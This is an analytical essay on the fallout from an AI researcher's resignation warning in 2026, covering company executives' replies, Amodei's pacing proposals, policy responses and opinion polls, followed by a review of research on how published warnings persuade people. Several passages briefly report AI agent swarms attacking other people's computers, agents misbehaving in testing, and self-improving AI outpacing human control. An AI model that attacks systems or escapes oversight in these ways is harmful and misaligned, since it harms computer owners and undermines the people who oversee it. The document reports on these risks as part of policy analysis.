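Companies had usually met such resignations with silence or a bland statement, but this time senior people still at Anthropic confirmed much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not go that far but called for "extreme caution".

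paddo argues that the replies made the thread famous, since safety researchers had been resigning with the same message for two years. That is plausible, because a reader who suspects one departing employee of exaggerating has less reason to suspect a manager who is staying. But the thread also appeared within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and nobody has separated the two effects.

The replies confirmed that some of the people building AI are afraid of it. Coxon had made a claim about what his colleagues believed, and they were well placed to check it. Their replies did not establish whether the fear is justified. Hubinger's 10 percent figure is a personal estimate of the risk over ten years, while Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, a little over four years away. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk before the end of 2030 would be a little over 4 percent.

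### What an editor might have changed

Coxon's thread has fewer than 400 words, less than half the usual minimum for a guest essay in *The New York Times*, and gives none of the sources the paper requires. An editor would probably have asked which executives expressed fear in private, and how many. An editor would also have queried the second sentence, where Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), and some critics put it at six weeks. The sentence was literally true, but it let readers assume that he knew Anthropic better than he did.

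He also wrote partly for insiders, using terms few general readers know, such as "RL run" (a round of training in which a system learns from rewards) and "speedrun alignment". Most readers evidently understood him without knowing these terms, because the sentence about gambling with their lives was clear enough.

A newspaper would have taken days to publish the piece and might have cut the line that made it famous. On X, the people best placed to contradict Coxon replied publicly within a day, and readers could see their names and jobs, which a newspaper's fact-checker could not have offered. But this kind of checking is unreliable because it depends on who chooses to reply. An employee who thought Coxon was badly wrong might have preferred to say nothing.

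Gatekeepers still had some role in the thread's release. Sceptics quickly noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts that follow AI policy had shared the thread within 15 minutes. The newspaper had evidently agreed to hold the story until he was ready. Rachel Carson's agent had sent out advance proofs of *Silent Spring* for a similar reason.

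### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei gave two reasons why he had become more worried. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. He wrote that this had been drastically speeding up progress since roughly the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

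He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
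3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He compared it to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that current models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His comparison is fair for laboratory research, but the letter also called for using the pause to write shared safety rules and have outside experts audit them. If the companies had done that in 2023, they would have had such rules before the summer of 2026.

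Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should decide what to do. Coxon wanted to take the decision away from private companies and was prepared to see a temporary ban. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and under his first step Anthropic still chose its own speed while outsiders watched. His plan would also protect the leading companies' commercial position, as he more or less acknowledged when he wrote that coordination would buy time without sacrificing that position. That is a reason to look closely at the details, though any slowdown the leading companies accept is likely to suit them in some way.

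### Congress and the White House

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action in the three days after the thread. Most were Democrats. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the thread "scary as hell". The main proposals were:

| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate |
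| Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Senator Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Set up a bipartisan select committee on AI |

Lieu and Moran had already introduced their bill when the thread appeared, and Sanders was drafting his. The thread gave existing ideas an audience, much as Carson's articles had done for scientists who already objected to DDT. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that AI needed to flourish.

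The House had only four working days left before a six-week break for the elections, and its Republican leaders showed no urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a bill about data centres and nothing broader. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

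President Trump acted sooner. On 29 September the heads of leading technology companies met him at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it had no legal force. Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility. The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

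Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But his government had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the global coordination that Amodei and Coxon wanted.

It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. The accord's use of outside evaluators resembles the first step in Amodei's essay, and Amodei was present. But the companies had also spent the summer explaining why their agents were attacking other people's computers, which would have brought them to Washington eventually.

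### Reasons for doubt

The science writer Philip Ball has objected, with some justification, that insiders are poor judges of such dangers. Coxon knew how to train a model on text, which is a different skill from predicting what a much more capable system would do, or how governments and companies would respond. Similarly, the physicists who built the bomb were experts on its explosive power but had no special insight into Soviet politics. People who think AI might end the world are probably also more likely than others to apply for jobs at Anthropic, which was founded by people who took that risk seriously, so ten worried employees would count as fewer than ten independent opinions.

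But insiders know some things that outsiders don't, such as how fast unreleased models are improving and how often agents misbehave in testing. Their testimony is most valuable on those subjects. Coxon said very little about them, perhaps because he was still bound to keep his employers' secrets.

Other critics repeated the 2023 charge that such warnings were marketing, which Coxon had tried to preempt by writing that "this is not a marketing stunt." Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies routinely list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, because investors can sue over risks they were not told about. The charge also fits Coxon badly, because he told people not to trust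 the company, said he was leaving the industry, and resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

There is stronger evidence that the launch was planned than that it was marketing. The timing of the *Wall Street Journal* article can hardly have been a coincidence. Some critics also pointed to links with fellowships that safety advocates fund, though paddo considers those claims weaker. Planning only confirms that somebody wanted the warning to spread. Carl Sagan's colleagues had hired a public relations firm to publicise nuclear winter, and that had no bearing on how high smoke would rise. In Coxon's case, the colleagues who backed him up still worked for the companies he was criticising.

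### What the polls recorded

Pollsters published many surveys on AI in the weeks after the thread, and headlines about them often implied that the thread had changed people's minds. Futurism titled its report on a Politico poll *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In it, Landymore (2026) described most Americans as believing that AI could destroy humanity, which people can believe without being terrified. To show that opinion changed in September, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after 8 September.

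Several useful earlier surveys asked the public about AI. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a March poll by Quinnipiac University. In late May, YouGov (2026) ran a poll for *The Economist* that asked about the speed of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an August survey.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers interviews from 18 to 21 September, after the thread. The other five polls came out between mid-September and early October: the one reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and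 Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Interviews take place before a poll's release, so some people in the earliest of these may have answered before they had heard of Coxon.

All the polls in the table are of Americans, and the questions are shortened.

| Date | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 30 March | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | More harm 55% | The Star |
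| Asked 29 May–1 June | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 65%; about right 22%; too slowly 1% | YouGov |
| Asked in August | Are you confident that AI will act in the public interest? | Democrats 44%; Republicans 56% | Rutgers |
| Reported 16 September | How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | At least moderate, about two-thirds | The Express Tribune |
| Published in September | Are you concerned about AI causing the end of humanity? | Liberals 61% (42% in 2023); conservatives 44% (45% in 2023) | YouGov |
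| Reported 18 September | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do; most would slow AI but not stop it | CBS News |
| Asked 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": Democrats 53%; independents 45%; Republicans 29% | YouGov |
| Released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%; somewhat 35%; not so or not at all 25% | Quinnipiac University |
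| Released 30 September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | More harm 53%; more good 34% | Quinnipiac University |
| Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast? | Most say yes | Associated Press |

Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life gives the cleanest comparison. The figure fell from 55 to 53 percent, a change small enough to be chance, after rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. A separate survey by Bentley University and Gallup found a similar rise before the thread. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults in that survey said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

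Most Americans already thought in June that AI was moving too fast, so the October AP-NORC result was not new. The share concerned about human survival was high, at 73 percent, compared with the 55 percent who were worried when Monmouth asked a similar question in January 2023. But the wording and the pollster were different, and hundreds of millions of people had started using AI in the more than three years between the polls. The thread may have added to the concern, which YouGov described as rising quickly in its poll of 18 to 21 September, but these numbers cannot show how much it added.

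Opinion changed most clearly along political lines. In 2023 about equal shares of liberals and conservatives feared that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the share had grown by 19 points among liberals but had not grown among conservatives. Part of this split probably predates the thread. Rutgers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI in late 2024, and that by August 2026 the two figures had almost exactly reversed. Trump returned to office between those surveys and made American leadership in AI one of his causes, so many people may have been judging AI partly by who was promoting it.

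The parties differed much less about what to do. In the Rutgers survey, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. These answers are closer to Amodei's position than to Coxon's, but 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

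People also worried more about misuse than about machines escaping control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. Coxon's thread was almost entirely about the second danger. Worry about the effects of AI was also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings.

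### The elections and a second essay

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates in both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But groups that campaigned for AI safety did well, and the industry's groups did poorly. Transformer thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Two months after the thread, the pause that Sanders proposed had not been enacted.

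On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the extinction statement that the center organised in 2023. The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that in February 2026 it had dropped its promises to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Some signers wanted AI to advance faster and presumably signed because they thought Anthropic hypocritical. As with the pause letter, the list of names did not show why each person had signed.

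On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

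The new idea was the speed limit, under which a company would have to wait a set time after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors did not seem concerned, as the company's shares rose about 8 percent that morning.

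Olle Häggström, the mathematician who had considered the pause letter a success, was scathing. After the first essay, he had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85.

The arithmetic supports Häggström on Anthropic's own promise. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a company could keep using its previous model for the same research while it waited.

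## What experiments show about the effect of published warnings

It is hard to tell what a single warning changed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. American use of DDT was falling before Rachel Carson wrote about it, and most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Some researchers have compared how news coverage and public opinion move together across many issues, which is realistic but leaves it unclear which caused the other. Others have randomly chosen who reads an article, or when newspapers print it. With enough people or weeks, random selection makes the two groups alike except for the article, so a later difference between them is probably its effect.

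### Coverage and concern

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave agenda-setting its name in a study of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They asked the voters about the main issues in the 1968 presidential election, and compared the answers with how much attention the news sources used locally gave each issue. In 1972 they reported a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the study compared only a handful of issues, and editors may have been covering what voters already cared about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed the second problem in the 1980s by paying people to watch a week of evening news that the researchers had secretly edited. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem.

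Media coverage seems to matter more when people can't judge an issue from their own experience. *Relationship Between Media Coverage and Measles-Mumps-Rubella (MMR) Vaccination Uptake in Denmark* cites earlier research in which the agenda-setting effect was minimal for petrol prices and strong for trade deficits. In Denmark, coverage and vaccination were correlated between 1998 and 2004, when fears about side effects were greatest. By this reasoning, coverage should matter a good deal for a technology most people have never used.

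What people want done about an issue also changes with the news. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987) compared the content of American network television news with changes in policy preferences from one poll to the next. The news accounted for a large share of the changes, and commentators had a particularly strong effect. Page and his colleagues conceded that commentators might only have been voicing a consensus that was already forming.

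In 1981 Allan Mazur argued that the more the press covers a disputed technology, the more people turn against it, whatever the tone of the coverage. If he was right, even a reassuring article about a safe reactor would add to opposition to nuclear power.

Mazur's evidence was indirect. He compared the amount of coverage with measures such as the size of demonstrations in a given year and the number of threatening letters, according to Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*. Demonstrators are seldom typical of the public, and because a large demonstration is news, protest may have caused the coverage. Gutteling tested the hypothesis on biotechnology, using data on both media content and public reactions, and the data did not support it. The few other tests found a rather weak relationship, according to *Il rischio alimentare in prima pagina* (2017), an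 Italian study of news about food risks.

Surveys in Japan suggest that the content of coverage matters at least as much as the amount. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology* compares surveys from before and after the news. Exposure to coverage of medical uses was associated with a 26-point higher chance of having a favourable impression of gene editing in 2018, but only a 13.5-point higher chance in 2019. Exposure to coverage of edited embryos was associated with a 12-point higher chance of an unfavourable impression in 2018 and a 29-point higher chance in 2019. These are correlations too, and people who already liked the technology may have been more likely to notice medical stories. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all coverage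 increases opposition. Mazur has kept that idea, and a later book of his has a chapter on "quantity of coverage theory".

### News in randomly chosen weeks

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White spent almost five years persuading American news outlets to take part in a randomized experiment. They recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and 33 joined the main trials. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as climate, immigration or jobs, and wrote their articles in the usual way. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and chose one at random for publication. They then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

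Posts rose by 19.4 percent on the first day. Extra posts over the week totaled about 13,000, or 62.7 percent of a normal day's posts and about 10 percent of a normal week's. The effect was roughly zero by the sixth day. It hardly differed between Democrats and Republicans, or between men and women. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles, though this may only mean that people who already agreed spoke up.

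This is a large effect for about three small outlets, and the random choice of weeks rules out the objection that editors were following the public. However, the researchers had looked for quiet weeks, when an article has less competition. They also note that a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* caused about a hundred times as much excitement on Twitter. A big newspaper can probably have a larger effect. After *The New York Times* reported on research into how fracking (using pressurised fluid to release gas from rock) affects drinking water, posts about water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day. The researchers picked this story themselves, so it is only an illustration.

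Discussion that fades in less than a week is unlikely to change a law unless something revives it, as the chemical companies' anger revived discussion of Carson's articles.

### What an op-ed does to its readers

An article can get people talking about a subject without changing their opinions. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested whether op-eds persuade readers. The researchers recruited 3,571 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and randomly assigned each person to receive one of five published op-eds or none. Everyone then answered the same questions about all five subjects. The researchers repeated the questions after 10 and 30 days without showing the op-eds again.

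All five op-eds moved readers towards the writer's view, by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. They had little effect on opinions about the other subjects, which suggests that people were responding to the arguments. About half the effect was gone after 10 days, but it hardly declined further by day 30. Coppock and colleagues suspect that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which soon wears off, and also gives readers information, which they keep. Republicans moved somewhat more than Democrats, as one might expect from libertarian op-eds, but both groups moved in the same direction.

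None of the five op-eds warned about a technology. Four argued for a flat tax, vouchers for veterans' health care, user fees for railways, and a more favorable view of Wall Street. The fifth, the closest to this subject, defended scientists who doubt "alarmist claims about the climate", and it had the smallest effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, employed two of the researchers and most of the op-ed writers, and paid the participants. It had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found, and the researchers had registered most of their analysis in advance.

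### Why one op-ed rarely moves a national poll

Coppock and colleagues estimated how many people an op-ed persuades by counting people as agreeing with the writer if they scored above the median of a group that had read nothing. By that definition, half of the group that had read nothing agreed, compared with about 70 percent of those who had just read the op-ed, a rise of 20 percentage points. The researchers chose this measure after registering their study plans, and with other cut-offs the rise averages between 13 and 21 points.

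The researchers estimate that an op-ed in *The New York Times* has about 500,000 readers, in a country of about 270 million adults.

1. The readers are 500,000 ÷ 270 million, or 0.19 percent of adults.
2. If half of the 20-point effect fades, 10 points remain after a month, so the op-ed has won over 10 percent of its readers, or 50,000 people.
3. Those people are 50,000 ÷ 270 million of the country, or about 0.02 percent.

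The share of the country that agrees with the writer therefore rises by about 0.02 percentage points, the same figure that Coppock and colleagues reached. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a pollster would have to interview about 24 million people to reduce it to 0.02.

An article as persuasive as the op-eds would need about 80 million adult readers to move national opinion by 3 points. Carl Sagan's 1983 article on nuclear winter went to more than 10 million people in *Parade*. If 10 million of the roughly 170 million American adults at the time had read it and responded like the op-ed readers, opinion would have shifted by about 0.6 points. The share who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose by one point that autumn, which fits either a small effect or none. If 30 million American adults had read Coxon's thread in 2026 and responded the same way,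 opinion would have shifted by 1.1 points, too little for the September polls to detect.

Op-eds may well persuade people less in practice than they did in the experiment. Participants were paid to read, while newspaper readers skip pieces that look dull or disagreeable, and they may find the opposite argument on the same page the next day. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out everyone who hears about an article from a friend or a television presenter. It also gives every reader equal weight, although some, such as President Kennedy, who admired Carson's work, had the power to change policy.

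### Experiments on warnings about AI

Critics of the 2023 open letters argued that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

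The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants still rated present harms as more likely. The table shows how much the headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
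| They will happen within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected their results for those that would have looked right by chance. After the correction, only the +0.18 figure was clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the June experiment, which had more participants and whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

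The experiments test only part of the critics' complaint. Participants could worry about both extinction and bias without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time, so attention to one danger may still displace attention to another. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made a weaker claim than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants also answered right after seeing the headlines, so the experiments don't show whether even the quarter-point effect lasted a week.

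Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave readers much more warning material. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' opinions. To check that reading could change opinions at all in one sitting, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on the catastrophic risks and major harms of AI. The analysis covers the 97 who passed a reading test.

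After reading the packet, people became more negative about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not, though this ratio measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Readers also trusted safety testing less. Their views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human workers or how far users and developers are to blame for harm. It was unclear whether their views changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, the subject of most of the famous warnings.

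Hou and colleagues measured the packet's effect by comparing the same people's answers before and after reading it. They asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times, so the change in those answers is fairly convincing. But they asked different questions about safety testing the second time, and people might have given gloomier answers to those without reading anything. Comparing these answers with those of the people who read neutral articles would have helped to settle this.

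The Harvard survey of March 2026 is weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

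People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. If this pattern is real, a warning mainly persuades people who find it new, and repeating it to people who follow the subject achieves little.

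But the audience was unusual, because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate on arrival was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, while AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but they did not survey anyone again at a later date.

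A changed survey answer also may not lead to political action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Based on their own tests of messages, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms, but people who agree with a message about jobs may want retraining schemes rather than limits on advanced AI.

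### Legislators and officials

Hardly anyone has run an experiment on the people who make policy. Coppock and colleagues came closest when they repeated their study with 2,181 professionals, recruited by emailing more than 32,000 addresses. The group included congressional staff and state legislative policymakers, along with journalists, academics, lobbyists and bankers. Reading an op-ed raised agreement with its author by 12 percentage points, compared with 20 among the public. On the researchers' broader scales, the average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, about half the 0.52 found among the public, according to the corrected figures in *Errata*. The op-ed on veterans' health care lowered the public's confidence in the government's service by 0.77 points out of seven but barely changed the professionals' confidence, perhaps because the professionals already knew the arguments.

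These results show that an article can persuade people close to power, at least when they answer an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers followed the professionals for only 10 days and got participants from about 7 percent of the addresses. A congressional aide persuaded by an op-ed may also work for a member who disagrees with it.

Other studies look at what governments did. *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, a research review, cites evidence that the amount and content of news coverage influence which science-based issues reach state agendas. Many bills that reach the agenda get no further.

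A study of the 2010 documentary *Gasland* is the nearest thing to a test of a single warning. The film showed Americans who lived near fracking sites setting fire to their tap water. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues traced its effects through internet searches, social media and newspapers from 2010 to 2013. They found that the film increased attention in all three, and that local screenings led to more protest, which made local bans more likely. Hart Energy, an oil and gas publisher, reported the study more cautiously, saying the film "may have" led to the attempts at bans. The caution is reasonable because nobody chose the screening locations at random. Activists probably held screenings where people were already uneasy about drilling, and some of those places might have passed a ban anyway.

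An older experiment suggests that the press may influence policy mainly through something other than public opinion. In the early 1980s Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues learned in advance about a television investigation of fraud in home health care. They assigned some Chicago residents to watch it and others to watch something else, and interviewed officials before and after the broadcast. Both the public and the officials came to see the problem as more important. But the researchers concluded that the policy changes that followed came from journalists and government staff working together on the story, not from the change in public opinion. The atomic scientists had worked with senators in much the same way.

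## What makes non-specialists believe a warning

Non-specialists usually can't check a warning's technical claims. Hardly anyone who read Carl Sagan's article in *Parade* could work out how much sunlight smoke absorbs, and hardly anyone who saw Jacob Coxon's thread had trained an AI model. Such readers judge a warning by cues such as the writer's job, motives and tone. Psychologists have tested these cues since the 1940s, usually by giving different people the same text and changing one thing about it.

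Readers rely less on cues such as a speaker's likability when they expect to need an opinion of their own. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message with two or six arguments from a speaker who seemed either likable or unlikable. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more after six arguments, whether or not the speaker seemed likable. Those who expected to discuss something else were swayed more by the likable speaker, regardless of the number of arguments. The Cambridge residents who spent four months judging Harvard's gene-splicing plan were like the first group, while most people reading a Sunday supplement are like the second. However, people can also use the number of arguments as a shortcut, without judging whether the arguments are good.

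### Oppenheimer or Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles, each under either a trusted or a distrusted name. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some booklets named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its author and others named *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, which the students thought was unrelated, 94 percent had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 percent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

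The table shows the net percentage of cases in which students had moved towards the article's position since the first survey.

| Article and source | Right after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Oppenheimer | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| Submarines, *Pravda* | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| All four, trusted sources | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| All four, distrusted sources | 6.6 | 14.0 |

The students learned as many facts from a distrusted source as from a trusted one. At first they refused to accept what they had learned from the distrusted source. A month later they remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with its source, so the trusted source had lost its advantage. Psychologists call the distrusted source's delayed gain in persuasiveness the sleeper effect. In a follow-up experiment, Kelman and Hovland (1953) reminded people of who had made the argument, and the difference between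 trusted and distrusted speakers returned.

Only 61 students were present for all three surveys, and they read the articles because a lecturer had asked them to. The experiment also could not separate the effect of a source's expertise from the effect of its honesty. Oppenheimer had a reputation for both, while *Pravda* might have been well informed about submarines but dishonest about them.

Rachel Carson's case suggests that honesty can make up for a lack of formal expertise. She had no doctorate and relied on the experts cited in her notes, yet many readers trusted her over companies that employed far more chemists but had pesticides to sell. The sleeper effect, which also helps cranks, may have helped her too, because people could repeat her story of the robins a month later without remembering her qualifications.

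### Speaking against one's interest

A speaker with a terrible reputation can still be persuasive when arguing against self-interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, explains that people trust a speaker who seems to have nothing to gain.

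Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found a similar effect with a speech in favour of protecting the environment. It persuaded more people when they believed the speaker had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience. Apparently, when a speaker says something readers don't expect from a person in that position, they conclude that the facts must have convinced the speaker.

This helps employees who warn about their own company. Many also give up pay or a job, which shows sincerity because an insincere speaker would be unlikely to do the same. Coxon, for example, resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it is evidence that the speaker believes the warning, not that the warning is correct.

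An executive who calls the company's own product dangerous seems to be speaking against self-interest, like the criminal who wants stronger courts, but readers may suspect, as critics did in 2023, that the warning helps the company. Speaking against self-interest is a reliable sign of sincerity only if readers are right about where the speaker's interest lies. In 1988 DuPont seemed to be acting against its interest when it promised to stop making CFCs, but it expected to sell the substitutes. Such warnings also become less surprising with repetition, and by 2026 the heads of AI companies had been warning about AI for years.

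### Asking for a policy

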